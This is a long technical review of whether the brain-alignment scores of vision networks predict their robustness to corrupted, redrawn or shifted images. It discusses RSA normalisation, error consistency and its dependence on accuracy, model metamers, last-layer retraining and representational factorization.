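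The difference between natural and synthetic images is also one of degree. Gifford and colleagues fitted a regression on photographs, leaving out those whose brain responses were most unlike the rest. The regression predicted responses to these unusual photographs less well than responses to ordinary ones, but better than responses to synthetic images.

### A problem with synthetic images in IT

Simple patterns are poorly suited to testing IT, which responds best to complex objects. In the new scans, the signal was strongest in early visual areas and weaker in higher ones. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025, preprint) therefore recommended the images mainly for testing models of lower visual areas.

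If Choksi and colleagues used these scans, their IT score for synthetic images may largely measure the same simple features as their V1 score. Activity patterns in different areas were similar for the synthetic images, even when the areas belonged to different people, so noise shared within one scan can't explain the similarity. If the two scores do measure the same features, IT alignment would correlate with robustness for the same reason V1 alignment does. Researchers could check this by removing the part of IT alignment that V1 alignment predicts and testing whether the rest still correlates with robustness.

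The scanning conditions differed too. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds during a long-term memory task, but each synthetic image stayed for two seconds during other tasks in a separate session. When Gifford and colleagues also used separate sessions for the fitting and test photographs, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points and the score on synthetic images hardly changed, so part of the apparent advantage of natural images had come from the shared sessions. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) notes that the two sets of scans also differ in preprocessing, and treats the synthetic set as a test under changed conditions instead of a pure replication.

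### Does V1 reward a preference for coarse detail?

The correlation in early areas may have a simpler cause, which is how much each network relies on fine detail. Kong and colleagues found that V1 neurons generally prefer coarser stripes than the units of standard networks do, so a network that relies less on fine detail should match V1 better. It should also depend less on texture, much of which is fine detail.

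Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested this by training three versions of each of eight convolutional networks. One version was trained only on clear images, another on mostly clear images and some mildly blurred ones, and the third on clear images and four strengths of blur equally often. Units in networks trained on more blur responded most strongly to coarser stripes.

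Training with strong blur improved networks' predictions of macaque neurons in V1 and V2 but not in V4 or IT. It also made the networks rely more on shape. Given images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, they chose the shape more than 60% of the time. Models that differ in blur training would show a correlation between early-area scores and robustness to changes of texture, as in Choksi's poster. Blur training also made many units respond to a wider range of stripe widths, so the preference for coarse stripes may not be the only cause.

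The benefit depends on the type of image change. Jang and Tong found significant improvements on 14 of 19 kinds of image degradation, including all types of blur and pixel noise. Strong blur training did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) classes noise and blur as changes mainly to fine detail, and fog and contrast as changes to coarse structure. A network can still recognise most objects without using fine detail, but it would lose much of a photograph's content if it ignored coarse structure.

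Training on coarse disturbances doesn't easily solve the problem. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Dong Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail as simulated fog. The network became more robust to other coarse disturbances but did worse on fog. V1 scores could therefore correlate positively with accuracy on noisy images but negatively, or not at all, with accuracy on foggy ones.

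Line drawings fit this explanation poorly, because their thin outlines are fine detail. If the explanation is right, alignment with early visual areas should predict robustness to paintings or stylised photographs better than it predicts robustness to line drawings.

Kong and colleagues' three correlations allow a rough test for adversarial attacks. The match in preferred stripe width alone would produce a correlation of 0.663 × 0.544 = 0.36 between V1 predictivity and adversarial accuracy, a little under half of the 0.772 they found. The partial correlation after removing the effect of stripe width is:

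(0.772 − 0.361) / √((1 − 0.663²) × (1 − 0.544²)) = 0.65

Stripe preference therefore seems to explain only part of the V1 relation. It may explain more than the calculation suggests, because one number per network is a crude measure of how thousands of units respond to detail. Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for corruptions or drawings.

### How normalisation can reverse a V1 ranking

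V1 scores based on RSA also depend on how researchers prepare the scans. Several earlier studies, including Leutenegger's own, had reported that networks with random weights matched V1 at least as well as trained networks. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced this result to how the scans were prepared.

A scanner measures activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost every image, so the response patterns for all images share a common profile. Researchers can remove this profile by subtracting each voxel's average response across images, and they usually also divide by the voxel's standard deviation. RSA then defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the correlation between their response patterns across voxels.

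Suppose four voxels respond to image A with 9, 5, 3 and 3, and to image B with 7, 7, 5 and 1. The two patterns correlate at 0.67, so their distance is 0.33. The voxels' averages over the two images are 8, 6, 4 and 2. Subtracting these averages leaves 1, −1, −1 and 1 for A, and −1, 1, 1 and −1 for B. The correlation is now −1 and the distance is 2.

If both images excited the common profile twice as strongly, the distance before subtraction would fall from 0.33 to 0.10, even though the differences specific to each image stayed the same. If the profile is not subtracted, the distances mainly reflect how strongly each image excites the area as a whole, which in V1 depends partly on the image's contrast.

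Leutenegger compared a small trained convolutional network with untrained copies, using brain scans of three people from the THINGS dataset and eight from NSD. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score for V1 minus the trained network's, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher.

| Normalisation of voxel responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
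| Over all trials in the experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The middle row differs between the datasets because the common profile varies from session to session. For each person, all 720 THINGS images in the analysis came from one session, so subtracting the average over the whole experiment did not remove that session's profile. The NSD images were spread over 30 sessions, whose profiles largely averaged out.

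The untrained network's distances, like the brain's when the profile was left in, depended more on overall strength than the trained network's did. But the untrained network did not predict the overall strength of V1's response better than the trained one. When Leutenegger removed overall strength from both tables of distances, the untrained network's advantage in NSD changed from +0.116 to −0.009. In THINGS without normalisation, an unexplained advantage of 0.021 remained.

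Regression avoids the problem because the common profile is a constant for each voxel, which the regression already fits. With regression, the trained network scored higher in both datasets, including for all eight people in NSD. The V1 correlations of Kong and colleagues and of the 2020 study also came from regression, so this problem doesn't affect them.

An RSA ranking of models by V1 alignment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the normalisation. The problem extends beyond one small network. Leutenegger found that trained and untrained versions of four of six standard ImageNet architectures differed significantly in opposite directions under different analyses of the THINGS scans. Choksi and colleagues do not mention in their abstract which normalisation they used. The choice could matter particularly for synthetic images like those in the NSD set, because some have only 4%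 of the original contrast and so excite V1 much less than the others.

A high V1 score may also be weak evidence that a model recognizes objects well. In both datasets, a baseline that recorded only brightness and contrast across the image predicted V1 better under regression than the trained network did. With a four-by-four grid, the median correlations in NSD were 0.417 for the baseline and 0.395 for the trained network.

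Leutenegger's paper is a single-author preprint and does not examine robustness. He wrote down 88 predictions before his analyses, and 24 of them failed. But before analysing the unnormalised NSD scans, he predicted that they would show the untrained network's advantage, and they did in all eight people.

### Region, species, recording method or score?

A study that finds a relation in macaque V4 and one that finds it in human V1 differ in more than brain region. Macaque studies mostly use electrodes and regression, while human studies use functional MRI and often RSA. Hoak and colleagues found a contrast between results on V4 and IT benchmarks and results on functional MRI benchmarks, which could therefore come from the species, the recording method or the images as easily as from the region.

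Choksi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing regions within functional MRI, using RSA throughout. Signal quality can still differ between regions, and a region may show no correlation only because its signal is noisy.

Jang and Tong's networks help to separate the other factors, because the researchers scored the same networks in several ways.

| Recordings and score | Images | Areas that strong blur training matched better |
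|---|---|---|
| Macaque electrodes, regression | Clear objects | V1 and V2 |
| Human functional MRI, RSA | Clear objects | V1 to V3 |
| Human functional MRI, RSA | Objects in pixel noise | Early and higher areas |
| Human functional MRI, RSA | Objects in noise with coarse structure | V1 to V4 |

For clear objects, the improvement was limited to early areas in both species, with both recording methods and both scores, so none of these differences is needed to explain the regional pattern. In the human scans, the blur-trained networks also scored better in higher areas when the objects were covered in pixel noise, so changing the images alone changed the pattern. This resembles Choksi's finding for higher areas, but it concerns only one type of training, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

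The results were less consistent for three vision transformers, in which blur training tended to improve the match to human scans but not to macaque neurons. The species, the recording method or the score must explain this difference, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

RSA and regression can rank networks differently even on the same recordings. For one person in THINGS, Leutenegger applied both to the same 501 voxels. The untrained network scored 0.028 higher under RSA, while the trained one scored 0.029 higher under regression. RSA can also miss differences in robustness. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which RSA scores did not differ significantly between two groups of networks, although one group was significantly more robust to shifted images.

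The choice of score may also help explain why Ren and Bashivan found no significant correlation between V4 predictivity on synthetic images and accuracy on drawings, while Choksi and colleagues found one between V4 alignment and robustness. But the studies also differed in species, recording method and adjustment for clean accuracy. Rescoring Choksi's 70 models on the macaque recordings, with both RSA and regression, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score.

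## Do behavioral scores track robustness better than neural scores?

Some behavioral scores probably do track robustness better than neural scores, but the reason is partly circular. Error consistency, a widely used behavioral score, measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images, and researchers usually compute it on sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. A model that recognizes more of these images tends to score higher even if its remaining mistakes are no more human-like. Measures that leave out a model's accuracy on distorted images have so far shown no positive relation with robustness to corruptions or drawings. Across Hoak and colleagues' 144 models, the average behavioral score predicted robustness to adversarial attacks even more weakly than the average neural score did.

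### Which objects do people and models confuse?

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) introduced the older of the two main benchmarks in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. It uses the same kind of choice between two objects as the test by Kubilius and colleagues, and it measures recognition when an object's appearance changes, such as with a change in viewpoint. According to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, humans, macaques and six network architectures all did the same task.

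The behavioral score compares how hard each image is for the model and for people, given a particular wrong alternative. If people pick "dog" over "bear" 95%, 85% and 70% of the time for three pictures of dogs, a network that does so 80%, 70% and 55% of the time correlates perfectly with them, although it is 15 percentage points less accurate on every picture. Accuracy still matters at the extremes, because a network that is nearly always right, or always guessing, has almost no differences between images to correlate.

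Networks diverged significantly from the primates. Nonhuman primates match people much more closely than networks do on this kind of test. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports an image-by-image correlation with humans of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets.

Because its images vary in viewpoint, this score is more like ObjectNet than ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. A correlation between the score and accuracy on foggy photographs or paintings would be fairly independent evidence, but no one appears to have published such a correlation.

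### How error consistency works

The confusion benchmark pools the answers of many people before comparing them with a model. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, instead compared individual observers image by image, scoring each answer only as right or wrong. If a person calls a chair a clock and the network calls it a truck, that counts as agreement because both were wrong.

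Two accurate observers will agree on most images even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

expected = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), which expresses the agreement above this level as a share of the most there could be:

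κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two observers who are each right on 90% of images would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. A κ of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how 45 vision models group the parts of an image, shows that the numerator of κ is twice the covariance between the two observers' patterns of right and wrong answers. So κ is exactly zero when their mistakes are unrelated, whatever their accuracy. But accuracy limits how large the covariance can be when the mistakes are related.

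### How accuracy limits kappa

If a person is right on 90% of images and a model is right on 50%, they agree most often when the person also recognises every image that the model does. They are then both right on 50% of the images and both wrong on 10%, so they agree on 60%. The expected agreement is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so κ cannot exceed 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, however human-like the model's mistakes are.

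| Model's accuracy (%) | Highest possible κ with a person at 75% | Highest possible κ with a person at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

The limit rises with a model's accuracy until the model is as accurate as people, then falls as accuracy increases further.

The effect was large in the 2020 experiment. One set of images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer. People were right on about 78% of these images and ResNet-50 on 18%. That difference in accuracy limited the network's average κ with the ten people to at most about 0.12. The measured value was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between people, so most of the gap would have remained even if ResNet-50's mistakes had matched people's as closely as its accuracy allowed.

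Geirhos and colleagues concluded from the low values that people and networks very likely use different strategies. That may be true, but these images are weak evidence for it. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) reanalysed the line drawings from the same experiment, and they too attribute the low consistency at least partly to the difference in accuracy.

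CORnet-S, the network that Kubilius and colleagues built to resemble the ventral stream, had an error consistency (κ) of 0.066 on the shape-texture images, no better than ResNet-50 and slightly worse than AlexNet at 0.080. Across the networks with Brain-Score results, error consistency was at most weakly related to any of the platform's scores. But every network was right on fewer than 30% of these images, so κ could not vary much, and even a real relation with V4 or IT scores would have been hard to see.

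Silhouettes were easier for the networks, which averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 75% for people. They were also the only images for which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had significantly higher error consistency (R² = 0.253). The two measures were unrelated for the shape-texture images and the line drawings, and negatively related for ordinary ImageNet photographs (R² = 0.214).

### Why a robust model scores higher

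Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a helpful way to separate accuracy from the similarity of mistakes. In their account, the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images and does the rest independently. If the person's accuracy is h and the model's overall accuracy is m, then:

κ = c × 2h(1 − h) / (h + m − 2hm)

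Suppose that two models each copy 40% of the results of a person who recognises 90% of a set of blurred photographs. One model recognises 50% of the photographs and the other 80%. Their scores are:

- 0.4 × 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.14 for the less robust model;
- 0.4 × 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.28 for the more robust one.

The second model's score is twice as high, although it copies no more of the person's results. Ranking many such models by κ would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy on blurred images. A researcher who correlated κ with scores on ImageNet-C, which also contains blurred images, would find a strong relation that came entirely from accuracy.

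Brain-Score's behavioral benchmarks include error consistency on the images from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Some of these images have added noise, blur or reduced contrast, and others are stylised pictures, silhouettes or sketches. The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, so a correlation between this benchmark and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch partly reflects a model's responses to the same images.

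Training can produce the same circularity. In the 2020 data, networks trained on more stylised images chose shape more often on the shape-texture images. As the share of shape choices rose from about 21% to 81%, κ rose from 0.07 to 0.20. These networks also became more accurate on the test, because shape was the right answer. The test images came from much the same technique as the training images.

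Brain-Score divides the value for each condition by the agreement between people, but the more robust model in the example would still score twice as high.

### What 52 models showed in 2021

Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing. Participants then chose among 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues also tested 52 models on the same images. They mainly measured accuracy and error consistency, averaged over the conditions within each set and then over the sets.

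The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, a clear change from earlier work. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across all 17 sets, and larger training sets helped more than new architectures did. Error consistency between models and people remained well below that between people, but in many cases it also rose with the size of the training set. Models made similar mistakes to one another even when their training methods differed a lot.

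Larger training sets therefore raised both accuracy on altered images and error consistency. Qian and colleagues point out that a narrower gap in accuracy raises the highest possible κ, which could explain the rise in consistency. The 2021 averages can't show how much of the rise came from more human-like mistakes.

The five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 relied on shape more often the more strongly they had been trained, which made them more human-like. But they also became worse at recognising images with random noise, and rotating an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. A behavioral benchmark that rewards the use of shape would therefore rank these models quite differently from one that measures accuracy on noisy images.

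Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for all 52 models by repeatedly resampling the images. The gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order after resampling, so the ranking is fairly stable overall, but not among neighbouring models.

The intervals for Brain-Score are approximate because the platform does not store models' answers to individual images. Among the 30 models with the highest error consistency, any of the top ten could have ranked second. Noise this large would weaken a correlation with robustness among models with similar scores, but it matters less in a population that ranges from AlexNet to the newest transformers.

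### Newer models and a measure less dependent on accuracy

Error consistency is still well below 1 for newer models on harder images. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distortions meant for models trained on internet-scale data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 between models and people. Pairs of people also fall short of 1, with κ averaging 0.489 and ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 in *More Accurate, Less Human*. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A value of 0.45 could be close to human level on one task and far below it on another.

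κ also depends on how a model's answer is read out. The tests used 16 categories, while ImageNet networks choose among 1,000, so Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each of the 16. Qian and colleagues found that, on line drawings, this averaging made the networks strongly favour some categories. Networks with the same bias then fail on the same images, which raises κ between them. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's activity, the unusually high agreement between networks largely disappeared.

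They proposed a different measure, decision variable correlation, which doesn't depend on this bias and depends much less on accuracy. For two categories, such as cars and planes, it works as follows:

- A linear classifier finds the weighted sum of a network's activity that best separates the two categories.
- Each image gets a value on this scale, which shows how strongly the network's activity favours "car" over "plane".
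- A second classifier does the same for recordings from a monkey's V4 and IT neurons.
- The score is the correlation between the two sets of values, calculated among the cars and among the planes separately and then averaged over all pairs of categories.

The correlation uses images from one category at a time, so a network's score depends on whether the cars that the network represents as least car-like are also the least car-like in the monkey's neural responses. Separating cars from planes well does not by itself raise the score.

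| Compared with monkey V4 and IT | Number | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The other monkey | 1 | 0.57 |
| Networks with standard ImageNet training | 43 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 9 | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard networks, the score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose (r = −0.70). The networks trained on larger datasets scored lowest on average, although this group includes CLIP, Noisy Student and Big Transfer, families that did well on altered images in the 2021 tests. Qian and colleagues did not measure robustness, but their results make a strong positive relation between this score and robustness unlikely.

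Their measure combines features of neural and behavioral scores, since the monkeys viewed the images passively and the "decisions" came from classifiers trained on about 100 neurons per animal. With only two monkeys, the 0.57 is also a rough estimate of how similar two brains are. Still, the contrast with error consistency is informative, because training on more data no longer seems to bring models closer to primate vision when the measure stops rewarding accuracy.

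### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise model metamers, artificial images that produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a model as a natural image does. The researchers made each metamer by starting with random noise and gradually adjusting the pixels until the activity matched closely. The model's later stages depend on that activity, so the model gives the metamer the same label as the natural image.

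People then saw the metamer and chose among 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People could barely recognise those from the latest stages for any of the ten standard-architecture networks in the first two experiments, including the five trained on larger datasets.

Recognisability measures what a model ignores and is calculated without the model's accuracy on noisy or redrawn images, so a correlation with robustness would not be circular. Across 26 models, the recognisability of final-stage metamers had weak negative correlations with accuracy on ImageNet-C (ρ = −0.16, P = 0.227) and on the altered images from the 2021 study (ρ = −0.17, P = 0.215).

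These P values fit a one-sided test with 26 models, whereas a two-sided test would imply just under 60. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet-C correlation is about −0.52 to 0.24, compared with −0.40 to 0.10 for 60 models. A strong positive relation is therefore unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

The mix of models may also hide a relation between metamer recognisability and robustness. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but the 2021 tests suggest that it makes networks worse on randomly damaged images. Training on larger datasets improves accuracy on altered images, but the late-stage metamers of such networks were still close to unrecognisable. Including both kinds of network would push the correlation towards zero or below, even if, among networks trained in the same way, those with more recognisable metamers were more robust.

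For adversarial attacks, the correlation was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models did better than the rest on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 (P = 0.099). Two versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant to attack, but people recognised the metamers of one far more often. That version filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its activity, while the other has the V1 front end of Dapello and colleagues.

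Feather and colleagues also compared metamer recognisability with Brain-Score's results for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four was significant after correction for multiple tests. Metamer recognisability and neural scores therefore measure largely different properties, and neither appears to predict corruption robustness well in the sets of models tested so far.

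### Which behavioral scores add information?

How much a behavioral score adds depends on whether a model can raise it just by recognising more of the altered images.

| Measure | Does accuracy on altered images affect it? | What a correlation with robustness would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency on noisy, stylised or sketched images | Yes, strongly when people and models differ in accuracy | Partly the same result measured twice |
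| Object confusions across viewpoints | Not directly for noise, weather or drawings | Fairly independent evidence for those changes, less so for ObjectNet |
| Recognisability of model metamers | No | Independent evidence, but the observed correlations are near zero |

Researchers could make error consistency more informative by choosing images that people recognise about half the time. The accuracy terms in Klein and colleagues' formula then cancel, and κ equals the share of copied results for any model. The highest possible κ still depends on the model's accuracy, so a model that recognises 80% of such images cannot score above 0.40. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and suggest an accuracy of around 75% as a practical target.

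A simpler check would take models with nearly equal accuracy on one set of altered images, such as silhouettes, and test whether those with more human-like mistakes are more accurate on images altered in another way, such as with added fog. Differences in silhouette accuracy could not explain a positive result. The 2021 images and answers are public, so the test would need no new human data, but no one appears to have published it.

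## How can a model predict neurons well and still fail on shifted images?

A model can do both because the two tests use its activity in different ways. For the neural score, researchers fit new weights to a layer's activity to best predict the responses at each recording site. For a robustness test, they use the network's own classifier, with its trained weights unchanged. A layer may contain the information needed to recognise a drawn chair while the classifier relies on something else, such as wood texture. A network can also predict neurons well with features that differ from the brain's in ways that matter for recognition.

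### The same features, two readouts

| | Neural predictivity | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The one that predicts the brain area best, often in the middle of the network | The last one |
| Weights | New ones for every recording site | The network's own |
| Images | Usually unaltered | Corrupted, redrawn or newly collected |
| Target | The recorded response | The correct label |

Suppose two networks have to tell dogs from chairs, and both contain a layer with the same two features. The shape feature s averages +1 for dogs and −1 for chairs. The texture feature t averages +1 for fur and −1 for wood. Both vary around these averages independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The networks differ only in their classifiers:

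- Network A answers "dog" if s is above zero.
- Network B answers "dog" if s + 2t is above zero.

For a dog in an ordinary photograph, s + 2t averages 3. Its standard deviation is 0.5 × √(1² + 2²) = 1.12, so the average is 2.68 standard deviations above zero and network B is right 99.6% of the time. A line drawing shows neither fur nor wood, so t averages zero, s + 2t averages 1, and accuracy falls to 81.4%.

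| Test images | Network A (%) | Network B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Line drawings, no texture | 97.7 | 81.4 |
| Dogs with wood texture, chairs with fur | 97.7 | 18.6 |

Suppose a site in IT responds in proportion to 3s + t, plus noise. Regressing its responses on either network's features gives weights close to 3 and 1, whatever weights the classifier uses. The two networks therefore get the same neural score at this site and every other. Their scores would also match on drawings, because their features are identical on every image. Someone choosing between them by clean accuracy and neural score would pick network B.

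*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* contains a general version of this argument. Let f be the step that turns an image into features and g the step that turns features into an answer. If two systems give different answers, they must differ in f, in g or in both. The neural score tests only f, so it cannot distinguish networks A and B, which differ only in g.

### When only the classifier is at fault

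Real networks can fail in the same way. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the birds were either waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest.

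| Training pictures with a matching background | Lowest accuracy, original backgrounds (%) | Lowest accuracy, plain grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained without mismatched backgrounds did worse than chance on the hardest combination of bird and background. With the background removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like, but its answers depended more on the background than on the bird.

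Kirichenko and colleagues repaired such networks by retraining only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background was unrelated to the type of bird. This method matched or beat the best specialised methods on standard tests. Retraining the last layer of large ImageNet networks also reduced their reliance on texture and background and made them more robust to some kinds of shift.

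Retraining only the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers, so a neural score from any earlier layer stays the same, even though the network's accuracy on difficult images may change a great deal. After retraining, the network's answers depend less on the misleading cue, although a linear classifier can still decode that cue from the features, as *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out.

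The layers before the classifier can also contribute to the failure. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a dataset made from handwritten digits and small photographs, in which a misleading cue matched the training labels perfectly. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, but training without the cue gave 87.75%, so some of the useful information had probably been lost before the last layer. *Freeze then Train* (2022) offers a theory that a network learns the useful features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the misleading features do.

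### Keeping pose apart from identity

A network's features can also suit neural prediction and recognition to different degrees. A network can cope with a change of pose by hardly responding to it, which is invariance. It can also respond strongly to pose, but along directions of its activity that it uses for nothing else. Lindsey and Issa (2024) call this factorization and measured both properties in a varied collection of networks in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*.

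They took 100 scenes, each with an object on a background, and made ten versions of every scene for each of four changes: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. For each change, they computed how much the network's activity varied:

invariance = 1 − (variance from this change / variance from all changes)

factorization = 1 − (variance from this change in shared directions / variance from this change)

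The shared directions are the ones that contain 90% of the variance from everything else, including which object is in the scene.

Suppose changing the pose produces a variance of 10 in network C, 2 of it in the shared directions, and all other changes produce 30. In network D, changing the pose produces a variance of 2, all in the shared directions.

| | Invariance to pose | Factorization of pose | Pose variance in shared directions |
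|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 | 2 |
| Network D | 1 − 2/32 = 0.94 | 1 − 2/2 = 0 | 2 |

Pose interferes with the other information by the same amount in both networks, so a classifier might recognise rotated objects about equally well from either. But many IT neurons respond to pose, and network C would predict them better because it still contains pose information.

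Lindsey and Issa compared these properties with how well the networks matched 12 sets of neural and behavioral data from macaques and humans. Networks with higher factorization consistently matched the data better, for all four changes. Networks that were more invariant to background and lighting also matched the data better. Invariance to pose and viewpoint was not associated with a better match, and some of those correlations were negative.

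The link between neural scores and robustness may therefore depend on the kind of shift. A network should do better on ObjectNet's unusual rooms if it ignores backgrounds and on its overturned chairs if it ignores pose, but of the two, only ignoring backgrounds tends to come with better neuron prediction. The changes did not include noise, blur or drawing style, although the lighting versions altered brightness and contrast.

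When Lindsey and Issa added factorization to classification performance, they could better predict the neural scores of networks left out of the fit, so the result is not a by-product of better classification. In several datasets, neural scores levelled off or fell among the best classifiers, as in the studies by Linsley and colleagues. This pattern disappeared when Lindsey and Issa predicted the scores from classification and pose factorization together. Their main results also held among ResNet-50 networks alone, and when they compared pairs of images instead of fitting regressions.

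Lindsey and Issa also tested factorization in the macaque recordings by mathematically altering the V4 and IT data so that differences between objects lay along the same directions as differences between images of one object. The amount of each kind of variance stayed the same, and so did invariance, but a linear classifier became much worse at identifying the 64 objects. Recognition thus depends on how the information is arranged as well as on how much there is. The evidence from networks is weaker, because they compared existing networks and did not train any to have higher factorization.

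### Comparing only the signals that separate categories

A regression score depends on everything that makes a neuron respond, including the object's category, its pose and the background. Qian and colleagues' decision variable correlation compares only the signals that separate one category from another, so it leaves out most of this information.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are less like monkeys by this measure. The main dataset came from two monkeys, but the decline also appeared when Qian and colleagues used recordings of 168 neurons from another monkey. In that test, which included fewer networks, the correlation between similarity to the monkey and ImageNet accuracy was −0.84.

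Adversarially trained networks scored slightly lower than standard ones, and the difference looks larger after accounting for accuracy. Among the standard networks, which averaged about 76% on ImageNet, scores fell as accuracy rose. The adversarially trained networks averaged about 70%, and a standard network with that accuracy would be expected to score about 0.32, but they averaged 0.27.

Regression can give the opposite result. For example, adversarial training raised the V4 and IT scores of Berrios and Deza's transformer. This may be because the training improves features that neurons respond to but that do little to separate cars from planes. The adversarially trained networks became very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, despite having different architectures. They seem to share a way of telling categories apart that differs from that of the monkeys.

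The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues always used the layer just before the output, whereas regression studies usually pick whichever layer best predicts a given brain area. In a very accurate network, the layer before the output may be specialised for ImageNet's categories, while an earlier layer still resembles V4 or IT.

The test images were also fairly easy to separate without understanding objects. A linear classifier trained on the pixels distinguished the category pairs with 70% accuracy, and its decision values correlated with the two monkeys' at 0.15 and 0.20. Both correlations are more than half the standard networks' average of 0.29. Some of the similarity between networks and monkeys may therefore reflect simple properties such as an object's outline or brightness.

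### Very different networks with the same score

If many networks predict a brain area equally well, their scores don't show which of them will work well on shifted images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested how often this happens, using 47 networks and brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. It repeatedly resampled the ten people to get a confidence interval for the best network's score in each region, and counted another network as equivalent if its average score fell inside that interval.

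In most regions, several networks scored equivalently. The highest-scoring networks across the visual cortex included V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video, two versions of CLIP, and VGGT, which is trained to work out the three-dimensional structure of a scene. VGGT has no object classifier, so a network can be among the best at matching the visual cortex without being able to name objects in either clean or shifted images.

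With only ten people, the intervals are wide, and more data might break some of the ties. The researchers also found a way to separate tied networks without more people. They used each brain region of one person to predict every region of another, which gave each region a characteristic profile. V1, for example, should predict early areas better than later ones. They computed the same kind of profile for each network and correlated it with the brain's.

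Networks with equivalent scores often had very different profiles, and no network matched the brain's profile as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks had the best ordinary scores but poor profiles in most regions. The researchers conclude that a high score may be enough to show that a network is useful for predicting the brain, but not that it works like the brain. They did not measure robustness, so it remains unknown whether networks with better profiles are better at recognising shifted images.

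### Which part of the response does a model predict?

Two networks can also get the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's response. Suppose the reproducible responses in a brain area vary along three independent directions, which contain 80%, 12% and 8% of the variance. A network that predicts the first direction perfectly and the other two not at all explains 80% of the total, and so does a network that predicts 80% of the variance in each direction. If an object's outline mainly affects the two smaller directions, only the second network captures much of its effect. Such differences could explain Ren and Bashivan's finding that equally good networks predict different responses to individual images.

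*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (May 2026) looks for such differences in real brain scans, in areas from V1 to V4. Eight people had each seen 515 photographs at least three times. The researchers split the repeats into two groups and found the directions of the response that one group reliably predicted in the other. The three most reliable directions accounted for 88.6% of the total weight. The researchers then measured how much of each direction a network's predictions covered, and called the result the network's recovery profile.

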